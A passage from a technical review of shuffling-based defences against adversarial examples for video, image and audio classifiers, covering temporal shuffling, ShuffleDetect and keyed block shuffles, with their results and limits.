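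An attacker can make better use of that common part. On I3D, accuracy is 61.1% when one frame from an ordinary attack is repeated throughout the clip, but 17.9% under a perturbation optimised to be static. The comparison is imperfect because repeating a frame also removes the video's motion. Still, the static result shows that a perturbation can work without varying over time, within the same budget of 4/255. I-FGSM does not normally produce such perturbations because its loss measures success only for the original frame order. Shuffling therefore exploits a weakness of the usual attack that other perturbations of this size need not share.

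### Why some video networks resist

Moving a perturbation by one frame can change its effect, even though a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Just One Moment*, trace much of this sensitivity to position to strides, the steps by which a filter advances through the clip. They attacked one frame at a time, with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, and measured how often each frame's perturbation fooled the network.

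On I3D, the attack worked much better on frames 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31. I3D's first filter spans five frames and advances two at a time, and the pooling layer after it again keeps every second position, so 32 frames shrink to eight. The filter's weights have average sizes of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10 across the five frames, so the network relies mostly on the last frame of each group. SlowFast has one branch that reads all 32 frames and another that reads only every fourth. Its vulnerable frames (1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29) are the ones that both branches read.

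These findings may explain why a small shuffle is enough on both networks, although neither paper develops this argument. One position in four has most of the influence, and each chunk of four frames contains one such position. After a random shuffle, that position keeps its original frame only a quarter of the time. Otherwise it receives a frame whose perturbation the attack computed for a much less influential position. In larger chunks, an influential position still has a one in four chance of receiving a frame from an influential position. This would fit the finding that I3D and SlowFast recover at every chunk size.

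ir-CSN has no such strides in its first layers and treats its input frames more evenly. With a budget of 16/255, perturbing even its least vulnerable frame fooled it 75.4% of the time. A perturbation made for one frame also tends to work on the frames next to it, so a short move does less to weaken it. Hwang and colleagues say that X3D behaves in the same way, and they give this transfer between nearby frames as the reason why both networks need a shuffle that moves frames much further.

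That explanation is incomplete for X3D. Accuracy recovers only to about 38%, even though the best setting of the defence draws frames from anywhere in the clip. Either X3D's perturbations transfer across most of the clip or something else keeps them effective after reordering. X3D's short clips may contribute, since a full shuffle moves a frame by 5.3 places on average in its 16-frame clips, compared with 10.7 in a 32-frame clip. No experiment has separated these possibilities.

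The evidence on I3D is also inconsistent. The later paper cites *Just One Moment* as having found low transfer between nearby frames on I3D, but *Just One Moment* reports relatively high transfer between adjacent frames on both I3D and ir-CSN, and no transfer only on SlowFast. I3D nevertheless recovers almost completely after shuffling, so transfer between adjacent frames does not reliably predict which networks shuffling will protect. The finding also casts some doubt on the argument from strides. If a perturbation made for a weak position still works when it moves to an adjacent, influential one, shuffling should not disable it so easily.

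### Photographs

The patch-size table that guided ShuffleDetect's design comes from an earlier experiment by Chitic, Topal and Leprévost (2022), in *Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Two Adversarial Attacks*. They ran targeted versions of BIM and evolutionary search on ten ImageNet networks, with a budget of 8/255 and pixel changes of 2/255 per step. BIM took five steps, and evolutionary search could run for up to 103,000 generations.

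Chitic and colleagues kept only adversarial examples to which the network gave the target label with a probability of at least 0.999. BIM produced the target label in all 1,000 runs, but only 549 met this threshold, compared with 716 for evolutionary search. The 437 examples per attack are those where both attacks met the threshold on the same photograph and network. The network classified these examples with more confidence than those in the later detection tests, which required only that the target label come first and limited BIM to 1/255. The researchers therefore chose the patch size of 56 pixels using attacks with different settings from those used to evaluate the detector.

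In the patch-size table, as patches grow from 56 to 112 pixels, the share of adversarial examples that keep the target label rises from 0.4% to 4.5% for evolutionary search and from 14.1% to 41.8% for BIM. Clean labels are also kept more often with larger patches, but their rate rises more slowly. For BIM, the rate for target labels is about 2% of the rate for clean labels at 32 pixels, 21% at 56 and 47% at 112.

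A perturbation can still have an effect after the image loses the target label. If it had none, the correct label should return about as often as a clean image keeps its label. At 56 pixels, it returns much less often. For BIM, the rate is 15.8% instead of 67.6%. For photographs, the results therefore support the weaker form of premise 2 and count against the stronger one.

Ordinary noise would not cause the remaining damage. Chitic and colleagues added random noise to a photograph of a brown bear and amplified the noise to up to three times its original strength. All three networks they show still ranked the correct label first, whether or not the image was shuffled. Amplifying adversarial perturbations, by contrast, could push even networks that the attacker had not targeted towards a wrong label once the image was shuffled.

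They also compared each perturbation's effect on these other networks before and after shuffling, with the equivalent clean image as the baseline. With 56-pixel patches, the shuffled perturbation changed the probability of the correct label at least as much as the unshuffled one in 67% of cases for evolutionary search and 64% for BIM. This may be because individual patches contain features that many networks respond to, while the arrangement of the whole perturbation is tuned to the network under attack. Shuffling would then destroy the tuning but leave the features.

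### Why larger patches preserve more of the attack

The same study shows that the attack's effect is spread over the image. Chitic and colleagues replaced one patch of a clean photograph at a time with the same patch from the adversarial version. Almost every patch, even at 16 by 16 pixels, raised the probability of the target label and lowered that of the correct one. But no single patch, even at 112 by 112 pixels, made the target label the most probable. The attack needs the combined contributions of more than one patch, and a larger patch keeps more neighbouring contributions in their original arrangement.

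This helps BIM much more than evolutionary search, probably because the two perturbations have different spatial structures. Chitic and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split the perturbations into frequencies. BIM's perturbations consist mainly of low frequencies, which vary slowly across the image, so pixels over a wide area brighten or darken together. Evolutionary search produces something close to white noise, which has no large-scale structure.

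They then removed one band of frequencies at a time from the attacked images. For both attacks, removing low frequencies reduced the target label's probability the most. BIM could fool the network with just the lower part of the spectrum, while evolutionary search needed almost the whole spectrum. When they shuffled the BIM images in 112-pixel patches, a wider range of frequencies was needed to reach the target label. Some of BIM's low-frequency perturbation therefore worked only in the original layout, but enough of the perturbation still worked inside the large patches to reach the target label.

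Measurements show that BIM and evolutionary search produce perturbations with different frequencies, and that BIM's survive shuffling better. The difference in frequency may explain the difference in survival, but this is a conjecture. BIM also changes every pixel, while evolutionary search leaves about 9.3% of the pixel values untouched and changes the rest in more varied ways. A direct test would shuffle perturbations that differ only in frequency. The paper illustrates the frequency results with one photograph and one network, which it describes as typical.

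With 112-pixel patches, 14 of the 23 possible reorderings leave at least one patch in place, so a different permutation could also have produced a noticeably different survival rate, especially if the object fills only part of the photograph.

Position may matter for patches as it does for frames, but neither study from this group tested it. A test like the video experiments would move an attacked patch to other locations and measure its effect at each one. It could also examine the role of stride. All ten networks halve the image's resolution five times, giving an overall stride of 32 pixels, so moving a patch by 56 or 112 pixels changes its alignment with the network's deepest layers, while moving it by 32 does not. The existing table cannot show whether this matters, because 32-pixel patches also destroy far more of the picture.

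### Perturbations that shuffling leaves intact

If a perturbation is identical in every frame, shuffling the frames does not change it. Then Pδ = δ, and the classifier receives Px + δ. The only remaining basis for premise 2 is the possibility that δ works less well on the shuffled video because the attacker optimised it for the original. The static attack of Hwang and colleagues uses this kind of perturbation, and it fooled the four networks on 72.5% to 91.7% of the unshuffled videos. They do not report how it performs on shuffled videos.

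By the same reasoning, an image perturbation that repeats one 8 × 8 pixel tile is unchanged by a shuffle at any of the four patch sizes in the table, since 16, 32, 56 and 112 are all multiples of 8. In a colour image, the attacker can choose only 192 values for the tile (8 × 8 × 3), so the perturbation would probably be weaker than an ordinary one of the same size. The Luxembourg experiments did not include a tiled perturbation.

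Other perturbations vary over time but do not depend on where the clip begins. Attackers developed them for live video, where they cannot know which frame the classifier will treat as the first. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* trains one that still works when its frames are rotated by any number of places, with the last ones moving to the front, and another that is the same in every frame. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2020) changes the overall colour of each frame and uses random rotations during training. The resulting perturbation is meant to work on any video and fooled the network 83% of the time. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023) describes a perturbation that tolerates shifts in time and fits videos of any length.

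A rotation is much milder than a shuffle because it keeps almost all neighbouring frames together. A 16-frame clip has 16 rotations but about 2.1 × 10¹³ possible orders. A perturbation that still works after rotation therefore does not need one exact position, but it may not survive a random order. Only the static version is guaranteed to be unchanged by shuffling, and even then the attack is not guaranteed to succeed.

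*Just One Moment* describes an attack that depends less on frame order. It adds the same precomputed perturbation to four frames in every 32, spaced so that one always falls on a vulnerable position wherever the clip begins. A perturbation built from 1,000 videos fooled I3D and SlowFast more than 70% of the time. A full random shuffle would break the spacing, but with eight vulnerable positions among 32, at least one of the four perturbed frames would still land on a vulnerable position about 70% of the time. The attack needs budgets of 32/255 or more, far above the 4/255 used in the shuffling experiments.

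A localized attack on an image can also avoid disruption if it fits inside one patch, because the shuffle moves it as a block. In the Luxembourg experiment, no single patch could produce the target label with a budget of 8/255, so such an attack would need a larger budget or have to be designed to work within one patch.

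## Turning shuffled copies into a decision by averaging or voting

A single random shuffle can make the classifier mislabel a clean input, or it can fail to disrupt an attack. Both main methods therefore run the classifier on several shuffled copies of the input and combine the results. Temporal shuffling, the video method, combines them into a new label that replaces the original one. ShuffleDetect, the method for photographs, counts how many copies get a different label from the original input and flags the input if the count is high.

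### How temporal shuffling builds a copy

Hwang and colleagues modified the chunk shuffle from their earlier experiments in two ways. In a chunk shuffle, a frame at the edge of a chunk can only move inwards, so they let each position draw on frames from both sides. They also kept short runs of consecutive frames together, which preserves some of the motion. The parameter h1 sets the furthest a frame may move, and h2 sets the number of frames in a run.

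The algorithm fills an empty clip from left to right. At position t, it draws a random starting frame t′ at most h1 places away from t, and draws again if t′ equals t. It copies h2 consecutive frames, beginning with t′, into the clip starting at position t. Then it moves to position t + h2 and repeats until the clip is full. Near the end of the video, it restricts the draw so that the copied frames don't extend past the last frame.

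The example is a ten-frame clip with h1 = 4 and h2 = 2. The first three draws in the table come from the paper's illustration, and the last two complete the clip.

| Position to fill | Allowed starting frames | Frame drawn | Frames copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 5 | 4 | 4, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 4 to 7 | 5 | 5, 6 |
| 5 | 1 to 4 and 6 to 9 | 2 | 2, 3 |
| 7 | 3 to 6, 8 and 9 | 9 | 9, 10 |
| 9 | 5 to 8 | 6 | 6, 7 |

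The shuffled clip is 4, 5, 5, 6, 2, 3, 9, 10, 6, 7. Frames 5 and 6 appear twice, and frames 1 and 8 are missing. No frame can keep its original position, because every run moves by at least one place.

### Choosing h1 and h2

Hwang and colleagues tested h1 values from 2 to 32 and h2 values of 1, 2 and 4 on each network. Longer runs kept accuracy on clean videos high, but often preserved enough of the perturbation's temporal pattern for the attack to keep working. For I3D they chose h1 = 3 and runs of four frames, and for SlowFast h1 = 2 and runs of two. On the other two networks they set h1 to 16, with runs of two frames on ir-CSN and single frames on X3D.

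The shuffle setting for I3D is mild. Each run of four frames comes from one to three places earlier or later in the video, so the action plays almost in order, with small jumps and repeats. On SlowFast, perturbations transfer well between positions four frames apart, so Hwang and colleagues kept h1 below 4 to prevent any frame from moving to such a position. I3D's most vulnerable positions are also four frames apart, so with h1 = 3 none of them can receive a frame from another. Frames move further on ir-CSN and X3D because of the transfer between nearby frames described earlier.

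The researchers chose these settings against I-FGSM with a budget of 4/255, using the same 1,900 videos they used for the final results, so the results for that attack are somewhat optimistic. They tuned the competing defences in the same way, so the comparison between methods is less affected than the absolute figures.

### Combining ten copies

The final method makes ten shuffled copies and combines the network's outputs. Hwang and colleagues call this an ensemble but do not specify whether they average the probabilities or take a vote. The two methods can produce different labels. Suppose the correct label's probabilities on three copies are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and a single wrong label has the remaining probability each time. Averaging selects the correct label, with a mean probability of 0.57, while voting selects the wrong one by two to one.

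Either way, extra copies help only a little. On I3D, accuracy under I-FGSM was 92.2% with one copy, 94.1% with ten and 94.4% with 100. On ir-CSN, it rose from 67.8% to 70.3% and then 71.8%. On X3D, it stayed about the same, at 37.5%, 37.6% and 37.3%.

The gain would be far larger if errors occurred at random across copies. If ir-CSN had an independent 67.8% chance of labelling each copy of each attacked video correctly, the correct label would win a majority among 100 copies for more than 99.9% of the videos. The actual figure is 71.8%, which means that the errors cluster on particular videos, which the network gets wrong in most of their copies. Ten copies are therefore a sensible number, since adding more would not average out the remaining errors.

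### Results against attackers unaware of the shuffle

Hwang and colleagues compared temporal shuffling with randomized smoothing, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.06, and with denoised smoothing, which adds a separate network trained to remove Gaussian noise. None of the three requires retraining the action classifier. Besides I-FGSM, they used the flickering attack, which changes the overall colour of each frame, and the one-frame attack, which alters a single frame by up to 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent.

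| Network | Defence | Clean | I-FGSM | Flickering | One frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | None | 100 | 0.3 | 29.3 | 0.4 |
| | Randomized smoothing | 77.9 | 44.4 | 34.8 | 42.5 |
| | Denoised smoothing | 88.3 | 60.1 | 36.8 | 63.3 |
| | Temporal shuffling | 97.7 | 94.1 | 82.8 | 97.7 |
| SlowFast | None | 100 | 2.3 | 36.1 | 3.3 |
| | Randomized smoothing | 77.8 | 45.7 | 40.9 | 55.5 |
| | Denoised smoothing | 92.2 | 51.5 | 46.4 | 74.8 |
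| | Temporal shuffling | 95.9 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 95.4 |
| ir-CSN | None | 100 | 8.3 | 31.9 | 9.9 |
| | Randomized smoothing | 75.8 | 51.7 | 39.3 | 51.7 |
| | Denoised smoothing | 89.3 | 67.6 | 40.8 | 74.3 |
| | Temporal shuffling | 88.1 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 86.5 |
| X3D | None | 100 | 1.8 | 36.7 | 1.7 |
| | Randomized smoothing | 80.9 | 63.0 | 51.6 | 62.3 |
| | Denoised smoothing | 90.1 | 74.4 | 56.3 | 81.3 |
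| | Temporal shuffling | 90.8 | 37.6 | 73.3 | 48.3 |

On I3D and SlowFast, temporal shuffling beats both kinds of smoothing by a wide margin against every attack, and it reduces clean accuracy less. On ir-CSN, it beats denoised smoothing against I-FGSM by only 2.7 percentage points. On X3D, it does clearly worse than both kinds of smoothing against I-FGSM and the one-frame attack.

The results against the flickering attack are the best evidence that the method works beyond the attack used for tuning. Shuffling restores accuracy to between 71.2% and 82.8% on all four networks, including X3D, while the smoothing methods never exceed 56.3%. Noise and denoising probably do little here because a uniform colour change doesn't look like noise, whereas shuffling breaks up the sequence of colours.

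Temporal shuffling has an advantage over a true permutation against the one-frame attack, because it can drop the altered frame from a copy altogether. The algorithm's odds imply that, at the I3D setting, a frame away from the ends of the clip is missing from about a quarter of the copies and in the wrong place in the rest. Accuracy on I3D under this attack is 97.7%, the same as on clean videos. At the X3D setting, the altered frame is missing from more of the copies, about 36%, yet accuracy reaches only 48.3%, presumably because the copies that still contain the frame outweigh those that don't.

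Combining shuffling with another defence helps most where shuffling alone is weakest. On X3D under I-FGSM, accuracy was 29.4% with weak noise alone (standard deviation 0.03), 37.6% with shuffling alone, and 70.9% with both. Clean accuracy was 83.9%. Hwang and colleagues had expected the combination to help because shuffling disrupts a perturbation's arrangement over time, while smoothing acts on its pattern within each frame.

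Adding shuffling to the denoiser at first raised X3D's accuracy under attack only from 74.4% to 76.1% and lowered its accuracy on clean videos from 90.1% to 79.3%. With a shorter move and longer runs (h1 = 3, h2 = 2), the combination reached 80.4% under attack and 86.5% on clean videos.

All of these attackers optimised their perturbations for the original frame order, but I-FGSM combined with EOT cuts the accuracy of shuffling on I3D to 0.6%. An attacker may also defeat the defence without planning for it. *FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that derives a pattern from one frame of an unrelated video and adds it to every frame of the target video. The paper reports that the attack remains effective against temporal shuffling, as the earlier argument about static perturbations predicts. The perturbations are also large, with image-quality scores that correspond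 to a typical change of roughly 8 to 10 levels out of 255, compared with a maximum of 4 for I-FGSM above.

The video results suggest that shuffling could also detect attacks, although Hwang and colleagues did not build a detector. Such a detector could flag any video whose label changes when it is shuffled. On I3D, one shuffled copy changes the label of 3.5% of clean videos, which would be the false positive rate. Under I-FGSM, the same shuffle raises the share of correct labels from 0.3% to 92.2%, so the detector would catch at least 91.9% of attacked videos. On X3D, the false positive rate would be 11.4% and the detection rate at least 35.7%. The detection rate could be much higher, because some videos may have moved from one wrong label to another.

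### How ShuffleDetect decides

Chitic and colleagues designed ShuffleDetect only to detect attacks. It needs no training and uses nothing from the network except its top label. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose 100 different random permutations of the 16 patches, each 56 pixels wide, leaving out the original order.
2. Classify the unshuffled image and store its label.
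3. Apply each permutation in turn, classify the shuffled image, and count it as a disagreement if the label differs from the stored one.
4. Flag the image if the number of disagreements reaches the threshold.

An image with 60 disagreements among 100 copies counts as adversarial at a threshold of 51% but as clean at 91%. The detector can often stop early, once the remaining copies can no longer change the outcome. At the 51% threshold, it can stop after 51 disagreements or 50 agreements.

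In their tests, Chitic and colleagues drew the 100 permutations once and reused them for every image. This saves time and makes the results easier to reproduce, but it could let an attacker learn the permutations. They also mention a variant that would rotate or mirror each patch as well as move it, but they did not test it.

### The test and its results

Chitic and colleagues took 100 clean photographs, ten from each of ten ImageNet classes, and ran eight attacks on every photograph against each of ten networks (two VGGs, three ResNets, three DenseNets, MobileNet and MNASNet). They kept an attack's results for a network only if the attack succeeded on at least 35 photographs. This rule removed targeted FGSM, the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack and a version of PGD that limits the sum of all pixel changes. That left 9,480 adversarial examples, 2,975 targeted and 6,505 untargeted, although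 the paper gives slightly different totals in places.

The table shows the share of images that the detector flagged, in percent, averaged over the networks.

| Images | Threshold 51% | Threshold 91% |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (false positives) | 32.7 | 15.0 |
| Targeted attacks, average | 100 | 99.3 |
| Untargeted attacks, average | 87.7 | 65.9 |
| Untargeted evolutionary search | 94.5 | 78.9 |
| Untargeted FGSM | 87.3 | 60.7 |
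| Untargeted BIM | 83.8 | 59.3 |
| Untargeted PGD, L∞ | 83.8 | 59.2 |
| Untargeted PGD, L2 | 79.0 | 51.4 |
| Untargeted Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 90.3 | 69.7 |
| DeepFool | 95.8 | 82.1 |

This detector easily catches targeted examples. On average, at least 99.6% of the permutations changed their labels, and the detector could use a threshold as high as 54% without missing any targeted example on any network. A target label usually has nothing to do with the photograph (one pair was "brown bear" and "pirate"), so a scrambled image is unlikely to keep it.

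An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, often that of a similar class, and the network may still predict that class when the patches are out of order. This would explain the lower detection rates, but Chitic and colleagues did not examine which wrong labels remained after shuffling. DeepFool is the easiest untargeted attack to detect, probably because it stops as soon as the label changes. Its examples lie just across the boundary between two labels, where a small disturbance is enough to push them back.

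BIM and the L∞ version of PGD have the same detection rate at the 51% threshold on all ten networks. They are almost the same attack with these settings, so the averages effectively include it twice. Both are harder to detect than most of the other attacks, so this slightly lowers the untargeted average.

Results also vary by network. At the 51% threshold, the detector flags more clean images on VGG16 than on DenseNet201 (38% compared with 26%), yet catches fewer untargeted attacks (77.5% compared with 94.1%). No choice of threshold would make up for that difference, so a defender who wants to use ShuffleDetect has a reason to prefer some networks to others.

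### Which threshold to use

Chitic and colleagues recommend a threshold of 51% because they regard the detection rate as the most important measure. For targeted attacks alone, 91% is clearly better, since it halves the false positives and misses fewer than one attack in a hundred. For untargeted attacks, the 91% threshold lowers the false positive rate by 17.7 percentage points but also lowers the detection rate by 21.8 points.

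Neither threshold is suitable when attacks are rare. In a stream of 10,000 images that includes ten untargeted adversarial examples, the detector would correctly flag about nine of the ten at the 51% threshold, but would also flag about 3,267 clean images. At 91%, it would flag about seven of the ten and 1,499 clean images.

Chitic and colleagues suggest that ShuffleDetect could be used as a first filter before slower, more sophisticated detectors. At the recommended threshold, it would send about a third of clean images on to the next detector. That may be acceptable if the second detector is accurate and can handle the volume, but a first filter should save much more work.

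### The cost of 100 permutations

The detector takes 7.98 seconds per image on average on an Nvidia V100, a graphics processor for data centres. Classifying the copies takes 98% of that time and shuffling them takes 2%, so the total depends on the network, ranging from about 2 seconds for MNASNet to about 13 seconds for ResNet152. The detector uses negligible memory because it stores little more than the permutations, one label and a running count. A defender with enough hardware could process all the copies at the same time and get an answer in roughly a tenth of a second, but each image would still need 101 passes through the network, compared with ten for temporal shuffling.

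Fewer than 100 permutations may be enough. Chitic and colleagues added permutations one at a time until the detector matched its average results with 100. At the 51% threshold, this took between 12 and 68 permutations, depending on the network. These numbers are probably too low because the researchers stopped at the first success and tested on the same images they had used to set the goal. A few lucky permutations could reach the goal before the results had settled. The researchers still recommend at least 100 because a defender seldom knows which attack to expect.

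### Why more shuffles do not cure false positives

ShuffleDetect combines many weak tests by majority vote, but the vote is only slightly more accurate than a single test. A single random permutation changes the label of a clean image 34.7% of the time, and a majority vote over 100 permutations still flags 32.7% of clean images. For untargeted BIM, one permutation changes the label in 80.6% of cases, and the majority vote flags 83.8%. For evolutionary search, the figures are 91.2% and 94.5%.

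If the votes were independent and every permutation had a 34.7% chance of changing the label of any clean image, the number of disagreements out of 100 would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 34.7 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.347 × 0.653) ≈ 4.8. Only about 6 clean images in 10,000 would reach 51 disagreements, which is more than three standard deviations above the mean, and practically none would reach 91. In the experiment, however, about a third of the clean images reached 51 and 15% reached 91.

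The explanation is that disagreement rates vary widely between photographs, as described earlier, and few are close to the average of 34.7%. Extra permutations only make the estimate of each image's own rate more precise. The standard error is at most 5 percentage points with 100 permutations and would be at most half a point with 10,000. The false positive rate would then settle at the share of clean images whose true rate exceeds the threshold, and adding more permutations could not lower it.

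The disagreement rates vary so widely that the votes must contain little independent information. The variance of a vote share based on n independent votes is p(1 − p)/n, and p(1 − p) is 0.227 when p is 0.347. Across networks and photographs, 36.6% of the clean cases had at most five disagreements, 4.1% had between 91 and 95, and 10.9% had more than 95. These extreme cases alone imply a variance of at least 0.086. Since 0.227/0.086 is about 2.6, independent votes would vary that much only if there were fewer than three of them. By this measure, the verdict from 100 permutations of a clean image is no steadier than one from three independent votes.

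Seven photographs lost their label under nearly every permutation on all ten networks, so the false positive rate is at least 7% at either threshold. On average, the networks also have other images that cause false positives. Even if the detector required 96 disagreements out of 100, it would flag 10.9% of the clean images, and it would miss more attacks.

The same dependence limits detection. The majority vote misses about 16% of untargeted BIM examples, whereas it would catch practically all of them if each permutation independently had an 80.6% chance of changing the label. About 2% of the examples kept the attacker's label under all 100 permutations, so the detector would miss them at any threshold.

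The votes may be dependent partly because every permutation rearranges the same 16 patches, so each copy is cut in the same places. If a grid line runs through the one feature that identifies the object, that feature is damaged in all 100 copies. Moving the grid or changing the patch size between copies would vary the cuts and might make the votes less alike. Chitic and colleagues propose studying the best patch size for very small and very large objects, but they kept one grid throughout. Varying the grid would not help with photographs that are recognisable only from their overall layout.

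Using 100 votes still has one advantage over a single permutation, because the defender can choose a threshold and trade detection for fewer false alarms. A single permutation allows only one rule, which is to flag any change. The temporal shuffling results follow the same pattern, with extra copies bringing small gains where most videos already recover and none where most do not.

### Later methods and near relatives

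Since 2023, researchers have mostly developed transformations other than shuffling. In video, *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models* (2024) describes frame shuffling as a recent defence but builds its own detector on vision-language models. *VideoPure* (2025) cites temporal shuffling and cleans the attacked video with a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to remove noise. The methods closest to shuffling also make several copies of the input, but shift each copy instead of reordering it.

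One such method, PatchShift, comes from *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025). It protects an anomaly detector that uses the vision transformer DINOv2 and learns from a few normal images. PatchShift moves the whole image by several small offsets and crops it, so the perturbation no longer lines up with the transformer patch grid that the attacker optimised it for. Because the image stays in one piece, shifting should disturb clean images much less than shuffling patches does.

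PatchShift takes the median of its copies' scores instead of the mean, because the perturbation may remain partly aligned with the grid after some shifts and produce extreme scores. These would distort the mean but have little effect on the median as long as they are a minority. For the same reason, a median would help with shuffled videos when an attack survives in a few copies, but not on X3D, where the attack appears to survive in most copies of many videos.

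*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) combines slightly translated copies at an earlier stage, by averaging the network's internal features, and the network then makes one decision from the average. Each translation samples the image at slightly different points, which breaks up the perturbation differently, and the averaging is meant to cancel the fragments. Averaging features requires the copies to stay nearly aligned. After a patch shuffle, the features at a given location would come from different parts of the image, so a defender would first have to move them back to their original places.

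*Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier* (2022) uses two networks instead of many shuffled copies. One is an ordinary classifier, and the other is trained on images whose pixels are shuffled within small blocks using a secret key. The detector joins the raw scores of both networks and uses them to decide whether the input is adversarial. Because the second network has learned to classify shuffled images, this design avoids much of the difficulty with premise 1, but the defender has to train that network first.

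Despite its name, the Shuffle Defence in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) modifies a series without reordering it. It picks at random from several methods, such as adding noise, smoothing the series or setting parts of it to zero.

### Audio

Several detectors for speech recognition use the same logic as ShuffleDetect. *WaveGuard* (2021) transcribes a recording before and after a transformation and flags it if the two transcripts differ by more than a set amount. Because the output is text, WaveGuard can measure how much it changed, while ShuffleDetect records only whether the label changed. Most of the transformations tested separated clean from adversarial recordings well when the attacker did not know about the defence.

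Reordering works poorly for speech because moving pieces of a recording changes the correct transcript, so premise 1 fails. The closest audio method therefore cuts the recording without reordering it. Yang and colleagues proposed it on the assumption that an audio attack depends on the complete recording. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes the detector as comparing the transcripts of segments with the transcript of the whole recording. These should largely agree for clean speech but not for adversarial speech.

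This detector has a weakness like the one localized attacks exploit in patch shuffling. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) acknowledges that an attacker can evade it by placing the whole malicious command in one section. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) later tested the method with three cutting points, and all of the study's attacks succeeded at each one. The researchers had built these attacks to work on many speech recognisers at once, not to target this detector in particular. That design may also have made the attacks less dependent on the recogniser receiving the complete recording.

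## Shuffling with a secret key

Temporal shuffling and ShuffleDetect use many random orders and a network not trained on shuffled inputs. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*, use a single fixed order instead. They train the classifier on images shuffled in that order, shuffle every later image the same way, and keep the order secret. They aim for recovery, so the system always outputs a label.

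### How the keyed shuffle works

The defender generates the order from a secret number, the key, and then takes these steps:

1. Cut the image into blocks of M by M pixels.
2. Write the values in each block as a list. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue), so the list has n = 3M² entries.
3. Reorder every list with the same permutation α, which the key determines. Position i of the new list receives the value from position α(i) of the old one: p′(i) = p(α(i)).
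4. Turn each list back into a block and put it where the original block stood.
5. Train the classifier on images prepared in this way, and prepare every test image with the same key.

For example, take a grey image with two rows, (10, 20, 50, 60) and (30, 40, 70, 80), and let M = 2. The left block becomes the list (10, 20, 30, 40). Suppose the key gives α = (2, 0, 3, 1), counting positions from 0. The new list is (30, 10, 40, 20). The right block, (50, 60, 70, 80), becomes (70, 50, 80, 60). The rows of the shuffled image are (30, 10, 70, 50) and (40, 20, 80, 60). In a colour image, a value can also change channel, so one pixel's red value may become another pixel's blue value.

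The keyed shuffle scrambles the contents of each block without moving the block, whereas ShuffleDetect moves whole patches. The keyed network has also learned to classify images shuffled in one fixed order, so the defence doesn't rely on clean images naturally tolerating shuffling.

All of the defence's protection comes from the attacker's ignorance of the key. Let f be the trained network and P the keyed shuffle, so that the system computes f(Px). An attacker who knows P can find a perturbation η that fools f on the shuffled image, reverse the shuffle on η, and add the result, P⁻¹η, to x. The network then receives P(x + P⁻¹η) = Px + η, and P⁻¹η is exactly as large as η.

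### Accuracy against an attacker without the key

AprilPyone and Kiya assumed that the attacker knows the shuffling method and the network's architecture, weights and training data, but not the key. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, with M = 4. The network labelled 91.55% of test images correctly when they were clean, and 89.66% under an untargeted PGD attack with a budget of 8/255.

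In that attack, the attacker shuffled the image with a randomly guessed key, computed the perturbation on the shuffled image and then reversed the shuffle. Ordinary PGD did slightly more damage, cutting accuracy to 89.17%, so guessing a key did not help. With a perturbation budget of 32/255, the attack with a guessed key reduced accuracy to 61.60%.

Their follow-up, *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), compares block sizes on CIFAR-10. Without the defence, the network's clean accuracy was 95.45% and PGD always succeeded. The last column gives the share of correctly classified images that PGD, with a budget of 8/255, made the keyed network misclassify.

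| Block size M | Values per block | Possible orders | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 4.8 × 10⁸ | 94.45 | 9.80 |
| 4 | 48 | 1.2 × 10⁶¹ | 91.84 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 192 | about 10³⁵⁶ | 85.12 | 4.00 |
| 16 | 768 | about 10¹⁸⁸⁴ | 76.22 | 3.42 |

Larger blocks lower clean accuracy because the shuffle destroys more of the image's fine structure. With M = 2, the image stays closest to the original, so a perturbation computed without the key works more often. A computer could also try every possible order, since there are fewer than half a billion. AprilPyone and Kiya recommend M = 4.

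Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) introduced the idea of a secret pixel order in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, where they permuted the pixels of the whole image. AprilPyone and Kiya measured the clean accuracy of that version as 65.16% on CIFAR-10 and 9.99% on ImageNet. Shuffling within 4-by-4 blocks instead gave 72.41% on ImageNet, compared with 73.70% for an undefended network, and PGD succeeded on 5.69% of images. A network trained this way works only with its own key.

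*Reordering image pixels to defend against adversarial attacks* (Ben Hamouda, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, proposes reordering pixels as data augmentation, which means adding altered images to the training data. One method reorders blocks along a Hilbert curve, a path that visits every cell of a grid and mostly keeps neighbouring cells close together. The other shuffles the whole image at random. The abstract reports higher accuracy against FGSM and PGD on three datasets, including under adaptive attacks, but does not give the size of the gains or mention a secret key.

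### A detector with a plain and a keyed classifier

The detector in *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier* uses the logits of an ordinary ResNet-18 and a keyed one. The two networks should give similar outputs for a clean image but different outputs for an adversarial example, because the attacker made the perturbation for the ordinary network.

The researchers trained the detector on 8,000 clean and 8,000 adversarial images, and tested it on 2,000 of each. They compared it with an earlier detector by Lee and colleagues, which has no keyed classifier. The table gives percentages. The JSMA attack alters only a small share of the pixels.

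| Attack | Plain classifier's accuracy | Keyed classifier's accuracy | AUC, two classifiers | AUC, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 91.6 | – | – |
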